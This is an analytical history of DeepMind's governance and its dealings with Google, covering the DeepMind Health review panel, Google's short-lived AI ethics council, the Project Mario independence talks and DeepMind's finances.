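DeepMind began working with the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, in July 2015, and set up a division called DeepMind Health under Suleyman in February 2016. Its main product was Streams, an app that warned doctors and nurses about acute kidney injury, sudden damage to the kidneys that can kill and has few early symptoms. The main sign is a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood, but busy staff may not see the test result for hours, so Streams sent the warning straight to their phones. It used a standard formula from the National Health Service (NHS) and contained no AI, but it needed access to patients' records.

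Suleyman therefore appointed nine unpaid outsiders as an Independent Review Panel. The chair was Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, and the others included Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, and Mike Bracken, who had run the British government's digital service. Huppert set out the terms in the foreword to the panel's second report, published by the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018):

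- Members had broad access to DeepMind Health's work, and could choose what to investigate.
- They did not have to sign non-disclosure agreements.
- They could commission outside experts of their own choosing, and DeepMind Health had to pay.
- The only thing DeepMind Health required of them was a published report every year.

Huppert knew of only one similar arrangement at any company. Suleyman and King (2017), in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*, said that DeepMind had picked people "who could be angry and critical". The panel had serious powers of inspection, far greater than any reported for the ethics board, but it couldn't block a contract or delay a product.

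DeepMind also announced the panel late, seven months into its work with the Royal Free, so the reviewers could only look back at how the work had started. In July 2017 Britain's information commissioner found that the arrangement, which had transferred 1.6 million patients' records, broke data protection law. DeepMind (2017) admitted that it had been wrong not to publicise the work when it began, and had done too little to tell patients about it or let them challenge it. In its defence, DeepMind pointed out that it had invited the reviewers long before any regulator or journalist criticised it.

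The panel's first report came out two days after the commissioner's finding. Some critics thought it much too gentle. medConfidential, a patient privacy campaign group, compared it to DeepMind offering "It wasn't me! Ask my mum" as an alibi. Quartz reported that the reviewers didn't seem entirely sure how DeepMind used AI on health data, despite their special access to its systems and staff. But the panel had warned DeepMind that its public reputation could undermine its work, according to Digital Health's *Deepmind Health should be 'more transparent about business model'*.

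### Bracken's resignation and Huppert's defence

Bracken left in December 2017. According to several people who spoke to Hodson, he had come to think the panel was closer to window-dressing than to real oversight. He asked Suleyman to give its members the accountability and powers of non-executive directors, and Suleyman scoffed. A DeepMind spokesperson said the company had "no recollection" of this. The panel's reports are consistent with the date of his departure, since the July 2017 report lists him as a member but he is not among the eight listed in June 2018.

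Non-executive directors are part-time members of a company's board who don't work in its management. They vote on major decisions, see the accounts, and owe legal duties to the company. As non-executive directors, Bracken and his colleagues would have had a right to hear about a plan to restructure DeepMind Health and to vote against it.

Huppert disagreed with Bracken. He told Hodson that the panel delivered "more radical governance" than Bracken had expected, because its members could speak openly and owed no duty of confidentiality. He had a point, since the reviewers could publish whatever they found. A director who learns something alarming in a board meeting usually can't tell the newspapers, and can lose a vote without the public knowing it took place.

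The two men were describing protections against different dangers. Publicity works on a company that cares about its reputation and hasn't yet made up its mind, as DeepMind seems to have been when it answered the criticism of 2017. It does much less against an owner that announces a decision it has already made. A vote would have helped only a little more in that case, because a company's sole shareholder can normally dismiss its directors.

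The June 2018 report was Huppert's last as chair, because the panel had set itself a term limit. It contained twelve principles for DeepMind Health and other companies in the field, and DeepMind Health agreed to let the panel judge it against them every year. Among other things, a company should protect privacy by design, avoid excessive profits from the public sector and leave room for competitors. None of the principles covers a change of ownership or requires the company to consult its reviewers beforehand.

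The reviewers chose DeepMind Health's business model and its relationship with Alphabet as subjects for that year, and Huppert wrote that "good enough" was not good enough for a company so close to Google. Digital Health's article on the report led with the call for more openness about the business model. In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, King (2018) welcomed the panel's "robust challenges" and called the arrangement "pioneering oversight".

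### The transfer to Google

Five months later, on 8 November 2018, Google reported that it had created a health division, Google Health. On 13 November, news came that DeepMind Health would become part of it. According to documents obtained under freedom of information law and cited by Hodson, DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. DeepMind refused to say when the discussions had begun, and said it had left only a short gap between telling the hospitals and telling the public for the sake of transparency.

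In 2016 Suleyman wrote that patients' data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". Hodson thought this promise seemed to have been broken. DeepMind replied that no contract had yet moved to Google and that none would without the hospital's consent. It added that making Streams a Google service did not allow Google to use the patients' data for its other products.

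DeepMind's reply was accurate, but it defended a narrower promise than the one Suleyman had made. He had ruled out any association between the records and a Google service. If a hospital agrees to the move and Streams becomes a Google service, the records in Streams are associated with a Google service in the ordinary sense of the word. The remaining promise, that Google would keep the records separate from the rest of its business, still protects patients to some degree.

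Google closed the panel after the transfer. Mallaby thinks it had good reason to, and there is a case for his view. Suleyman had designed the panel for a small British unit with a handful of NHS contracts, while Google Health was to be a much larger business. Few companies would pay a group of outsiders to investigate whatever they liked and publish the results, and Google had never agreed to do so. The panel's record was also mixed. One member had left, and critics complained that it had been too lenient with DeepMind.

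On the available evidence, the critics have the stronger argument. They hold that the panel existed for precisely this situation. The public had worried about DeepMind Health mainly because Google owned it, and the reviewers had just spent a year examining that relationship. A new panel with new terms might well have suited Google Health better, but that would have been a reason to replace the old one after it had reported on the transfer. It's hard to see why a company confident in its plans for the data would have objected to one more report.

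Hodson saw the episode as a warning about the peripheral parts of DeepMind, and wondered whether Google would apply the same logic to AGI. The comparison is limited because no contract like the Review Agreement backed the panel. But Suleyman's promise about patient data was public, specific and less than three years old, and the hospitals still got only three days' notice.

### The council that lasted a week

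In March 2019 Google announced an outside panel of its own, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, to complement its internal process for applying the AI Principles it had published the year before. Piper (2019) reported in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* that the council was to have eight members and meet four times that year. Its subjects would include the use of AI by authoritarian states, unfair results from algorithms, and whether Google should work on military applications.

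Google's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, had provoked a staff revolt in 2018. ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week* presents the council as an attempt to avoid another revolt. Google's appointees included Dyan Gibbens, the chief executive of a drone company. Her appointment revived the dispute among staff, according to an extract from Piper's article on the website of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

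Opposition to a different member, Kay Coles James, brought the council down. She was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, and many employees objected to her views on transgender people and immigration and to her organisation's scepticism about climate change. Nearly 2,500 of them signed a petition for her removal (Johnson and Lichfield, 2019, *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council, so we made one*). Google shut the council down on 4 April, little more than a week after announcing it. In a note added to *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), Google said that the council couldn't function as planned "in the current environment" and that the company was "going back to the drawing board".

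If the council had survived, it could have advised Google on military work at four meetings a year, and Google could have ignored the advice. Its collapse is better evidence of how Google picked the members than of whether outside oversight can work. Still, when the members became an embarrassment, Google could quickly end the council with a few lines on a blog, because nobody outside the company had any right to keep it going.

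### The body that was to review DeepMind

In May 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that the last of these bodies, an ethics board staffed mainly by senior Google executives, would review DeepMind's work. The paper's reporter, Parmy Olson, then identified the board on Twitter as the Advanced Technology Review Council, according to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, a Verge article from that month. The council was reportedly Google's highest review board.

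The reports don't name the council's members or say whether anyone from DeepMind had a seat. The word "highest" suggests that the council could overrule other reviewers inside Google and perhaps stop a project, but no published rules confirm this. It is also unclear whether the council inherited any of the ethics board's rights over AGI. The Wall Street Journal's report apparently didn't mention the ethics board.

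The change of membership matters more than the missing rules. DeepMind's founders had asked for an independent board because they were worried about what Google might do with their technology. The new council would instead have Google's executives judge DeepMind. If Google's cloud business wanted to sell a DeepMind model to an army, colleagues of the people making the sale would do the final review. They could still refuse, as executives sometimes do when a deal would damage the company's reputation. But they would be protecting Google's interests as they saw them, and could change their minds when those interests changed.

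DeepMind's public statement that month did not discuss the council. A spokesperson told The Verge that the laboratory had "both operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support". Its staff had already heard about the new arrangement in April, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). Hassabis told them in a video call and also said that the talks about making DeepMind more independent had failed.

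## How did DeepMind try to become a separate company under Alphabet?

DeepMind's leaders opened talks with Google on independence in autumn 2015, soon after Page announced Alphabet and the ethics board held its fruitless meeting at SpaceX. They code-named the effort Project Mario. At first they wanted DeepMind to become one of Alphabet's bets, with a board on which neither side had a majority. When Google backed away from this in late 2016, they prepared to leave altogether and start a public-interest company with money from outsiders.

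Most of the dates and sums here come from one book, Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, which relies heavily on Hassabis. The Council on Foreign Relations, where Mallaby is a fellow, says he also talked to business partners of Hassabis. The Council doesn't name them, but they may include Google's negotiators.

Parmy Olson broke the news of the talks in The Wall Street Journal in 2021, and her book *Supremacy* (Olson, 2025), first published in English in 2024, is the main check on Mallaby's account. It covers the same years and relies heavily on former employees and unnamed people who knew the documents. Olson and Mallaby agree on the outline of the plans but disagree about the order of events and, in places, about who was going to pay.

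### Why the founders wanted control

Hassabis and Suleyman wanted independence for somewhat different reasons. According to Olson, Hassabis expected DeepMind to stop improving its models as it neared AGI, then invite the world's best mathematicians and scientists to take the models apart and work out how to control them. He compared this to calling in the Avengers. Suleyman thought Hassabis was too focused on numbers and theory, and that AI would be safe only if people governed it, however good the mathematics was.

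A board that included outsiders was an obvious answer to Suleyman's worry. Hassabis's plan also required independence, because someone had to have the power to halt the work. If DeepMind stopped just before the most valuable invention in history, a parent company that had funded the research for years could order it to continue.

Olson told Hendrix (2024), in *The Race for AI Supremacy*, that Hassabis was concerned about corporate control of AI, not killer robots. Legg's estimates of the chance of extinction suggest that this was not true of DeepMind's founders as a group, but it does describe the purpose of Project Mario. A new board could decide who directed an AI system, though it could do little about one that escaped human control.

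### A board of nine

The August 2015 reorganisation gave the founders an opportunity because Google told them that DeepMind could become one of Alphabet's bets, as Olson recounted on the podcast Keen On America. They proposed a board that Mallaby describes as 3-3-3, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents.

Olson describes the same arrangement and names six of the nine directors. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman would represent DeepMind, and Page, Brin and Pichai would represent Alphabet. The other three would be independent commercial directors. The board would oversee the daily running of the company and decide by majority. Olson calls Page the chief executive of Alphabet and Pichai the head of products at Google, titles they held at the same time only for the few weeks in 2015 when the reorganisation was under way. This supports Mallaby's date for the start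 of the project, though Olson may just have been using Pichai's old title loosely.

With nine members present, a proposal needs five votes.

| Who votes in favour | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's three members | 3 | Fails |
| DeepMind's three and one independent | 4 | Fails |
| DeepMind's three and two independents | 5 | Passes |
| Alphabet's three and two independents | 5 | Passes |
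| DeepMind's three and Alphabet's three | 6 | Passes |
| All three independents and one member from each company | 5 | Passes |

If Alphabet's three members proposed that DeepMind supply an army with software to recognise vehicles from the air, and DeepMind's three members objected, each side would need two of the three independents to win. Alphabet would win in four of the eight ways the independents could vote. If one independent were absent and the other two disagreed, the vote would be tied at four to four and the proposal would normally fail, unless the chairman had a casting vote. An absence therefore helps whichever company wants to leave things as they are.

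The independents could usefully settle disputes between DeepMind and Alphabet, but they could not protect the public from a decision on which the two companies agreed. If Hassabis and Page both wanted to rush an AGI into use, their six combined votes would be enough to overrule everyone else. Whoever chose the independents could also largely predict how they would settle disputes.

Olson reports that a separate, fully independent board of six trustees would hold DeepMind to its social and ethical mission. DeepMind would publish the trustees' names and decisions, whereas it had kept the ethics board's membership secret. The founders approached a former US vice president, a former CIA director and Barack Obama. One well-informed source told Olson that several of the people approached agreed to serve. She named Al Gore as well as Obama on Keen On America, and told Hendrix that the founders had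 also contacted people connected with the United Nations and various universities.

A former CIA director would have been an odd choice of trustee for a company whose technology was off limits for "intelligence purposes", if Hassabis's wording of the 2014 ban is accurate. The founders seem to have wanted trustees whom Google would be embarrassed to overrule. But Olson describes the trustees' task without mentioning a veto, and if they had no vote on the company's business, they would have had to rely on Google's wish to avoid embarrassment.

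A more basic weakness of the 3-3-3 board was that Alphabet would still own the company. The founders would have needed rules in the company's charter, or a contract, to stop Alphabet from replacing the directors.

### What Google stood to gain

Google had its own reasons to consider the plan. Mallaby mentions the burden of managing DeepMind and the effects on Google's reported profits and share price.

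DeepMind was a burden for Google to manage because it was a research laboratory eight time zones from headquarters, had its own culture and often asked for special terms. As a separate company under Alphabet, it would take its disputes to its own board.

From early 2016, Alphabet reported Google's results separately from those of its "Other Bets". While DeepMind belonged to Google, its losses reduced the reported profits of the business that investors cared about most. Moving DeepMind to Other Bets would make Google look more profitable. Alphabet's total profits would stay the same unless DeepMind became so independent that Alphabet no longer had to include its results.

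Such a change can have a larger effect on share prices because investors often value a company at a multiple of its yearly profit. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017. If investors were paying 25 times profits, removing that loss from the books would in theory add about £7 billion to the value of the shares. The real gain would have been smaller, since investors can read both columns and Alphabet would have kept paying most of the bills. Even the full £7 billion would have been a modest gain for a company worth several hundred billion pounds.

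It also doesn't seem to have persuaded Porat, the chief financial officer. Three people familiar with the effort have since told reporters that she was among the Alphabet executives who opposed making DeepMind a standalone unit. The executives considered AI too strategic to let go. They also contrasted DeepMind with Google's self-driving car project, which became a separate Alphabet company, Waymo, in December 2016. Waymo could expect to sell to the public and to other businesses, while DeepMind's only customer was Google.

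### Money of its own

The executives had a point about customers, but DeepMind's leaders had plans to earn money elsewhere. One plan was to charge health services, since Suleyman's health division was already working with London hospitals. The hospitals were unlikely to pay hundreds of millions of pounds. The National Health Service is short of money, and DeepMind Health's own reviewers later told it to avoid excessive profits from the public sector.

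The other source was the financial markets. Mallaby reports that DeepMind set up a trading team of about 20 people, which it later disbanded. DeepMind first discussed a joint venture with BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, whose representatives came to London in December 2015, according to people familiar with the project. DeepMind then decided to continue alone. Its program analyzed large amounts of market data to predict prices, and in simulations it sometimes outperformed the market.

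Trading appeals to a laboratory that wants to be left alone because it requires no shops, sales force or partner with a say in the research, but it does require capital. To cover a loss as large as the one in 2017 with a 10 per cent return, DeepMind would have had to invest about £2.8 billion of its own money and earn that return every year. A program that only sometimes beats the market in simulations can't be relied on to do this, and real trades also carry costs and move prices.

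Former employees have said that the project faded away because the markets were difficult even for AI and Hassabis's attention was elsewhere. Without it, DeepMind had no large income from outside Google, and so had a weak case that it could support itself.

### The talks of 2016

DeepMind's leaders met Page four times in early 2016 to discuss the plan. Page ran Alphabet and had a close bond with Hassabis. On Keen On America, Olson attributes much of DeepMind's freedom within Google to that bond.

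In March, during these talks, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in Seoul. The match made DeepMind famous. It presumably strengthened the founders' position with Page, who had played Go as a student and had discussed it with Hassabis just after the sale. But it also gave Google a better reason to keep the laboratory. Olson writes that Google's executives saw AlphaGo as a way back into China, which the company had left in 2010. They hoped that a match there would improve relations, as a visit by American table tennis players had in 1971.

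A fifth round of talks in the summer produced a term sheet, which sets out the main points of a deal before lawyers draft the binding contracts. A term sheet usually leaves each side free to change its mind, but this one was still progress for DeepMind because it put Google's agreement in writing.

Google's attitude had changed by the autumn. On 21 November 2016 Drummond, Alphabet's chief legal officer, told DeepMind that there were "concerns". Days later Pichai explained them, arguing that AI had become central to Google's search and cloud businesses.

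Pichai had been saying much the same in public. In Google's letter to shareholders that April, he predicted that computing would shift from mobile phones to AI. DeepMind strengthened his case in July, when it announced that its software had cut the energy used to cool Google's data centres by up to 40 per cent. Now that DeepMind had saved Google money in its most expensive buildings, Google was unlikely to see it as a side project like laying broadband cables.

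The part of his argument about search is the weaker half. Google could have licensed DeepMind's work on search without controlling the company, and Olson reports that the founders offered Alphabet an exclusive licence to the advances they made to improve search. Google also had plenty of its own AI researchers in Google Brain.

The argument about cloud computing is harder to answer. A cloud business rents computers and software to other organisations. In 2016 Google's was well behind Amazon's and Microsoft's, and offering AI that nobody else had might have helped it catch up. An independent DeepMind could have refused some of those customers or sold to Google's rivals as well. A licence limited to search would presumably also have kept DeepMind's models out of Google's cloud service unless DeepMind agreed to include them. Armies rent cloud computing too, so the dispute affected how much of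 the 2014 ban would remain, although nobody has reported that either side brought up military customers in these talks.

### Two accounts of the term sheet

According to Olson, Google first told the founders that it had dropped the idea of making DeepMind an Alphabet company because DeepMind had become too important to its business. It then offered a compromise in which DeepMind would partially separate, with its own trustees to oversee the building of superintelligence, and Alphabet would keep a share of the ownership. The term sheet came with this compromise. A source familiar with the agreement said Google committed to supporting the new organisation for ten years, and Olson said on Keen On America that the sum was $15 billion. Hassabis told colleagues with some pleasure that Pichai himself had signed.

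Mallaby dates a term sheet to the summer of 2016, before Google's retreat, and the $15 billion to 2018. There were probably two documents, and Olson or her source may have treated them as one. Her chronology is hard to follow here because she introduces the term sheet before the match in Seoul and says the founders considered and rejected Altman's nonprofit model while he was still preparing for OpenAI's December 2015 launch.

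Mallaby's order of events is more convincing. He dates Drummond's message to the day, which suggests that he saw an email or diary, or talked to someone who had one. His order also makes more sense of Google's behaviour, because if Google had already decided in 2015 that DeepMind was too strategic to be a bet, it would have had little reason to go through five rounds of negotiations on making it one. Mallaby may be less reliable on why Google hesitated, since that part of his account probably draws heavily on people from DeepMind's side of the negotiations.

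### The plan to walk away

After November 2016 the founders could no longer count on Google's consent, and they worked on a plan that did not require it. They would leave and set up a new organisation, which they called a global interest company, with $5 billion in pledges from outside backers.

British law has no such category, although the name resembles the community interest company, a form that Parliament created for social enterprises. The founders meant to use an older form, the company limited by guarantee, which is common among charities and other nonprofits. In an ordinary company, shareholders own the business, receive dividends and can sell their shares. A company limited by guarantee has no shares and pays no dividends. Its members each promise to pay a small sum, often £1, if it fails, and its directors must follow the purposes written in its charter.

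Having no shares would have solved the ownership problem that the 3-3-3 board left open, because nobody could have acquired the new company by buying its shares, as Google had done with DeepMind. But it would also have made it harder to keep staff. Google, Facebook and most start-ups pay researchers partly in shares, and the new company would have had to match their offers in cash.

Olson writes that the founders hoped to make DeepMind a global interest company, with Google's approval. It would be a little like a branch of the United Nations and devote most of its staff and money to areas such as new medicines, health care and climate change. In *AI’s Journey from Good Intentions to Supremacy and Exploitation*, a summary of her book, she writes that Google agreed to let DeepMind become "something like a non-governmental organization". According to thevergetoday, Olson had already mentioned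 nonprofit status as one of the founders' suggestions in her 2021 newspaper report.

Olson also says that Google would have held some of the shares, but a company limited by guarantee has no shares. The lawyers may have planned two companies, with a nonprofit at the top and an ordinary company beneath it in which Google could own a stake. OpenAI later adopted roughly this structure. Alternatively, the founders may have used one name for two plans, first for the company they would build if Google refused and later for the one they hoped Google would accept. That would explain why Mallaby's version relies on outside money while Olson's relies on Google's.

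The $5 billion was a large sum for a research laboratory, though not extravagant. It was worth about £4 billion at the early 2017 exchange rate, which would have covered DeepMind's losses for fourteen years at their 2017 level, but its administrative expenses for less than six years at their 2019 level of £717 million. An independent DeepMind would also have had to buy computing power at market prices, quite possibly from Google.

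Reid Hoffman made the first large pledge, $1 billion, which was a fifth of the plan's target. He made it in January 2017 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, where AI researchers, executives and philanthropists had met to discuss how to keep advanced AI beneficial. He had the money because Microsoft had completed its purchase of LinkedIn, the networking site he co-founded, the month before.

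Hoffman was an unexpected source of help, given how betrayed Hassabis had felt over OpenAI. By early 2017, Hassabis had either got over it or wanted independence badly enough to accept the help anyway. If Hoffman was worried about a single company owning AGI, supporting two laboratories that no company owned may have been a reasonable hedge.

### What stood in the way

Olson reports that Hassabis and Suleyman hired investment bankers to plan the separation and two London law firms to design its legal structure. They also consulted a leading British specialist in commercial disputes who had worked on deals for Shell, Vodafone and the mining company BHP Billiton. Friendly reorganisations don't usually require a disputes specialist, which suggests the founders foresaw that this one might become hostile.

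According to Mallaby, the advisers saw obstacles in the contracts that tied DeepMind's people and technology to Google, and these turned out to be a harder problem than money.

- **Employment contracts.** The researchers worked for a company that Google owned. They could resign, but they would have to serve out their notice, and Google could use the time to offer them more money to stay.
- **Non-compete and hiring clauses.** A non-compete clause stops someone who leaves from working for a rival, usually for a fixed period. A hiring clause stops people who leave from recruiting their old colleagues. Together they could have kept Hassabis from starting a new laboratory and from taking his team to it.
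- **Intellectual property.** Under British law an employer normally owns what its researchers invent and the code they write in the course of their work. The staff could have left with what they knew, but AlphaGo and everything else that DeepMind had built would have stayed behind.

The advisers listed ownership of intellectual property as an obstacle, which suggests that the 2014 Ethics and Safety Review Agreement did not let the founders take DeepMind's most valuable technology with them. The agreement probably covered only a finished AGI, not the systems DeepMind would need to build one.

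The founders' side planned to answer these difficulties by arguing that everyone had a stake in who controlled AGI, and that this public interest should count against Google's private contractual rights.

English law leaves some room for such an argument about non-compete clauses, because courts treat them as restraints of trade and enforce them only if they are reasonable for the parties and for the public. The leading case, which the House of Lords decided in 1894, concerned Thorsten Nordenfelt, a Swedish maker of guns and ammunition who had sold his business and promised not to compete with it anywhere in the world for 25 years. The Lords enforced the promise after he broke it.

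That is a discouraging precedent for DeepMind's founders. Judges generally enforce non-compete clauses more strictly against people who were paid well for their business than against ordinary employees, and Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman were sellers as well as employees. The argument might have worked better for the researchers they hoped to take along. It would have done little to help them get the intellectual property, because a court that declines to enforce a non-compete clause doesn't hand over the employer's patents and code.

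The public-interest argument would also have had some force outside the courtroom. Google would have been reluctant to sue a group of well-known scientists for trying to give AGI to humanity, especially with a former president among their possible trustees. But the founders would have had to leave to find out how reluctant Google was, and they would have spent months or years in litigation while OpenAI and Google Brain continued their research.

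Olson writes that Suleyman wanted the new rules between DeepMind and Google to be legally binding, but when staff learned of the plans in 2017, three years after the sale, neither he nor the other leaders could explain how this would work. Nobody could say clearly whether DeepMind could take Google to court if Google later decided to use DeepMind's AI for military purposes, a question that the 2014 ban should have settled. The leaders asked employees to draft rules against using the technology for human rights abuses or for "bad purposes" in general, but nobody could say exactly what the bad purposes were.

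### The man who decided

DeepMind's leaders met with Google's again in January 2017. DeepMind now had Hoffman's pledge and the outline of an alternative, but the meetings ended in an impasse. It also became clear that Pichai would make the decision.

As long as DeepMind remained inside Google, it was part of the business that Pichai had to run. Page was still the chief executive of Alphabet and Pichai's superior, and he had heard DeepMind's founders out four times the year before. But he and Brin had withdrawn from the daily running of Google to spend time on projects such as flying cars.

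Olson thinks Pichai had no time, and probably little desire, to help one of Google's most valuable units leave. She describes him as busy with Google's return to China, where he had a use for DeepMind. Google wanted AlphaGo to play Ke Jie, the 19-year-old Chinese player then ranked first in the world. Hassabis was uneasy, because a win would look like another machine crushing another human and a loss would spoil the triumph in Seoul. He offered Pichai a compromise, a match with a new version of the program that ran on a single machine with a Google chip. If it lost, DeepMind could say it had been testing a lighter system. Pichai accepted the compromise, which would let Google advertise its machine-learning software and cloud service to Chinese companies.

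The match took place that May, and the Chinese authorities blocked nearly all coverage of it. The arrangement still shows the difficulty the founders faced in January. They could talk about the future of AGI with Page, who had been interested in it since before he met them, but they had to persuade Pichai to give up DeepMind's technology, which he needed for products Google was selling that year.

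## Why did the plan to split DeepMind fail, and how did the talks end?

Early in 2017, with the talks at an impasse, Pichai proposed dividing DeepMind in two. Its research would leave Google and become a semi-independent body under Hassabis. Its applied work, which turned research into products, would move into Google under Suleyman. The negotiations led to a signed term sheet in 2018, with $15 billion of funding over ten years, but the deal collapsed that spring. Google ended the talks in April 2021.

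Mallaby's biography is the main source for 2017 and 2018, as it was for the earlier rounds of talks. The Wall Street Journal first reported that the talks had ended. Most of the financial figures come from DeepMind's filings at Companies House, Britain's company register.

Pichai had objected the previous November that search and cloud computing needed DeepMind's AI. Under his proposal, Google would keep the people who adapted DeepMind's research for those businesses, and Hassabis would get the research. It would also give each man his own organisation to run. They later became estranged, though it isn't clear how badly they were getting on by early 2017.

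### What the licence would have controlled

Under the plan, a technology licence would link the two halves. The research body would own what it invented, and Google would have the right to build those inventions into its products on agreed terms.

Much of the control over military use would then have depended on the wording of the licence. Many licences contain a "field of use" clause, which limits what the other party may use the technology for. Suppose Hassabis's researchers built a program that transcribed speech over heavy background noise, Google offered it to cloud customers, and a defence ministry rented it to transcribe intercepted radio traffic. If the licence excluded military purposes and obliged Google to pass the exclusion on to its customers, the research body could order Google to stop, and could sue if it refused. If the licence covered every purpose, the researchers would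 have only the 2014 ban to rely on, if it survived the split. Nobody has published the licence's terms, but a company paying for the research would probably have asked for broad rights.

A well-drafted licence would have been easier to enforce than the ban. Google owned DeepMind outright, so DeepMind could hardly have sued it for breaking a promise. A research body with its own board could have sued, provided that "semi-independent" meant Google couldn't replace that board.

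The researchers would still have struggled to enforce it. They might never have learned who was renting the program, and they would have had to sue their own employer. Everyone deciding which customers to accept would have worked for Google. Suleyman, who had pushed harder than the other founders for ethical oversight, would have been one of them. That would have provided some protection, but only while he stayed in the job.

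### From Aviemore to the term sheet

DeepMind's leaders announced the plan to their staff in June 2017, at a meeting in Aviemore, a resort in the Scottish Highlands. Ten days later they were dealing with a document that had been heavily amended, presumably by Google's lawyers. The terms were still changing, which may explain why, in Olson's account, nobody could tell employees that year whether DeepMind would be able to take Google to court.

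Hassabis took a risk by telling his staff so early that independence was coming. The announcement gave Google more reason to agree, since disappointed researchers might leave for its competitors, but it also made it harder for Hassabis to reject a poor offer. The amendments suggest that Google did not feel much pressure.

The plan went to Alphabet's board of directors early in 2018. It needed a good case because Alphabet would be paying for a laboratory it no longer fully controlled. The two sides then signed the term sheet. Olson and Mallaby both give the figures of $15 billion and ten years, and Olson published them first, so they are among the better-supported details of the talks.

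The money came to $1.5 billion a year, or about £1.1 billion at the time. That was generous by 2018 standards, since DeepMind's expenses were only £780 million in 2020, but they passed £1.2 billion in 2021. Axios reported that OpenAI's projected loss for 2026 was nearly as large as the whole ten-year sum. An independent DeepMind that wanted to compete with OpenAI would probably have needed more money from Google or someone else well before the ten years were up.

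### The collapse, and Suleyman's departure

In April 2018 John Giannandrea, who ran both search and AI at Google, left for Apple. The deal with DeepMind collapsed afterwards. His departure plausibly contributed, because Pichai had just lost his most senior AI executive to a competitor and would have had to explain why he was loosening Google's hold on its most famous AI laboratory. This is an inference about motive, and Google's executives may have had other doubts. The term sheet was probably not binding, so Google would have faced little legal risk in withdrawing.

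DeepMind also approached Joe Tsai, a co-founder of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, presumably for money. The founders' earlier plan for a global interest company had also relied on outside backers, including Hoffman, who had pledged $1 billion. Tsai was rich enough to help, but Alibaba competed with Google in cloud computing, and the United States and China began a trade war in 2018. Officials in Washington and London would have scrutinized an AI laboratory that left an American owner with the help of a Chinese company's co-founder. The approach didn't lead to a new company.

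Meanwhile, Suleyman's part of DeepMind was moving into Google anyway. Google took over his health division after November 2018. DeepMind placed Suleyman on leave in August 2019, and in December he announced that he was joining Google to work on AI policy. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that his leave followed staff complaints that he bullied them, which an outside lawyer had investigated. Suleyman apologised and accepted that he had driven people too hard.

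By the end of 2019, Google had gained much of what Pichai's proposal would have given it, including DeepMind's health work and Suleyman, but Hassabis had not gained the independent research body that was supposed to come in exchange. Page, DeepMind's main sympathiser, also stepped down from Alphabet that December.

### The end of the talks in 2021

Much less is known about the last two years of talks. In May 2021 Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal that DeepMind had told its staff in late April that Google had ended the talks. According to Singh's summary of Olson's report, DeepMind's leaders had proposed options including a partial spinout and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. The founders argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build.

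Google told DeepMind that nonprofit status made no sense given how much it had spent on the laboratory. This explanation comes from Olson's sources, not from a public statement by Google. DeepMind's spokesperson played the matter down, telling The Verge that "of course" the laboratory had explored "different structures within the Alphabet group" over the years, as quoted in *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. That fairly describes the plan to become one of Alphabet's bets, but it omits the plan to leave Alphabet with $5 billion in funding from others.

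In November 2021, about six months after the news broke, Alphabet did turn a drug-discovery offshoot of DeepMind into a separate business (Kahn, 2021, *DeepMind spins out new Alphabet company focused on drug discovery*). Hassabis became chief executive of the new company, Isomorphic Labs, which built on AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Alphabet had given the status that the founders wanted for the whole laboratory in 2015 to a medical business that Google's search engine and cloud service did not depend on.

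### A laboratory with one customer

DeepMind's finances gave it little bargaining power. It lost £282 million before tax in 2017, Business Insider reported, more than double the £127 million it lost the year before. The full loss for 2017 was £302 million, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million*. In 2018, the year of the term sheet, the loss grew to £470 million. Staff costs alone were £398 million, nearly four times DeepMind's revenue.

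At the end of that year DeepMind had debts of £1.04 billion due within twelve months, including a loan of £883 million from its owner. Thomson (2020) reported in *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount* that Google waived £1.1 billion in 2019 and that DeepMind's parent had agreed to keep funding it. While DeepMind belonged to Google, one part of the group owed the money to another, so waiving the debt cost Alphabet's shareholders nothing. The debt would have mattered a great deal in a separation, because a new company that owed Google a billion pounds would have had to stay on good terms with it.

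DeepMind then became profitable, at least on paper. The table's figures for 2019 and 2020 come from TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable—and more enmeshed in Google’s business* (2021), and those for later years come from the company's own accounts.

| Year | Revenue (£ million) | Administrative expenses (£ million) | Result (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 265 | 717 | Loss of 477 |
| 2020 | 826 | 780 | Profit of 44 |
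| 2021 | 1,365 | 1,254 | Profit of 102 |
| 2022 | 1,081 | 1,010 | Profit of 61 |
| 2023 | 1,527 | 1,391 | Profit of 113 |
| 2024 | 1,325 | 1,114 | Profit of 174 |

The change in 2020 came from revenue DeepMind earned by providing research to another company in the group, not from new customers. An anonymous source told CNBC that this income depended on how much Alphabet chose to pay and "can be entirely arbitrary", according to *Google's health AI startup turns profit for 1st time* in Becker's Hospital Review.

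The later accounts support the source. From 2020 onwards, DeepMind's revenue was 6 to 19 per cent higher than its expenses every year, and the two rose and fell together. When expenses dropped by £244 million in 2022, revenue dropped by £284 million. A business with outside customers doesn't normally lose income because it cuts its costs. The pattern looks more like an agreement under which Google covers DeepMind's costs and adds a margin, a common arrangement between multinationals and their research subsidiaries, often for tax reasons. DeepMind paid a dividend of £175 million in 2023, according to its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024), so some of the money went back to the group.

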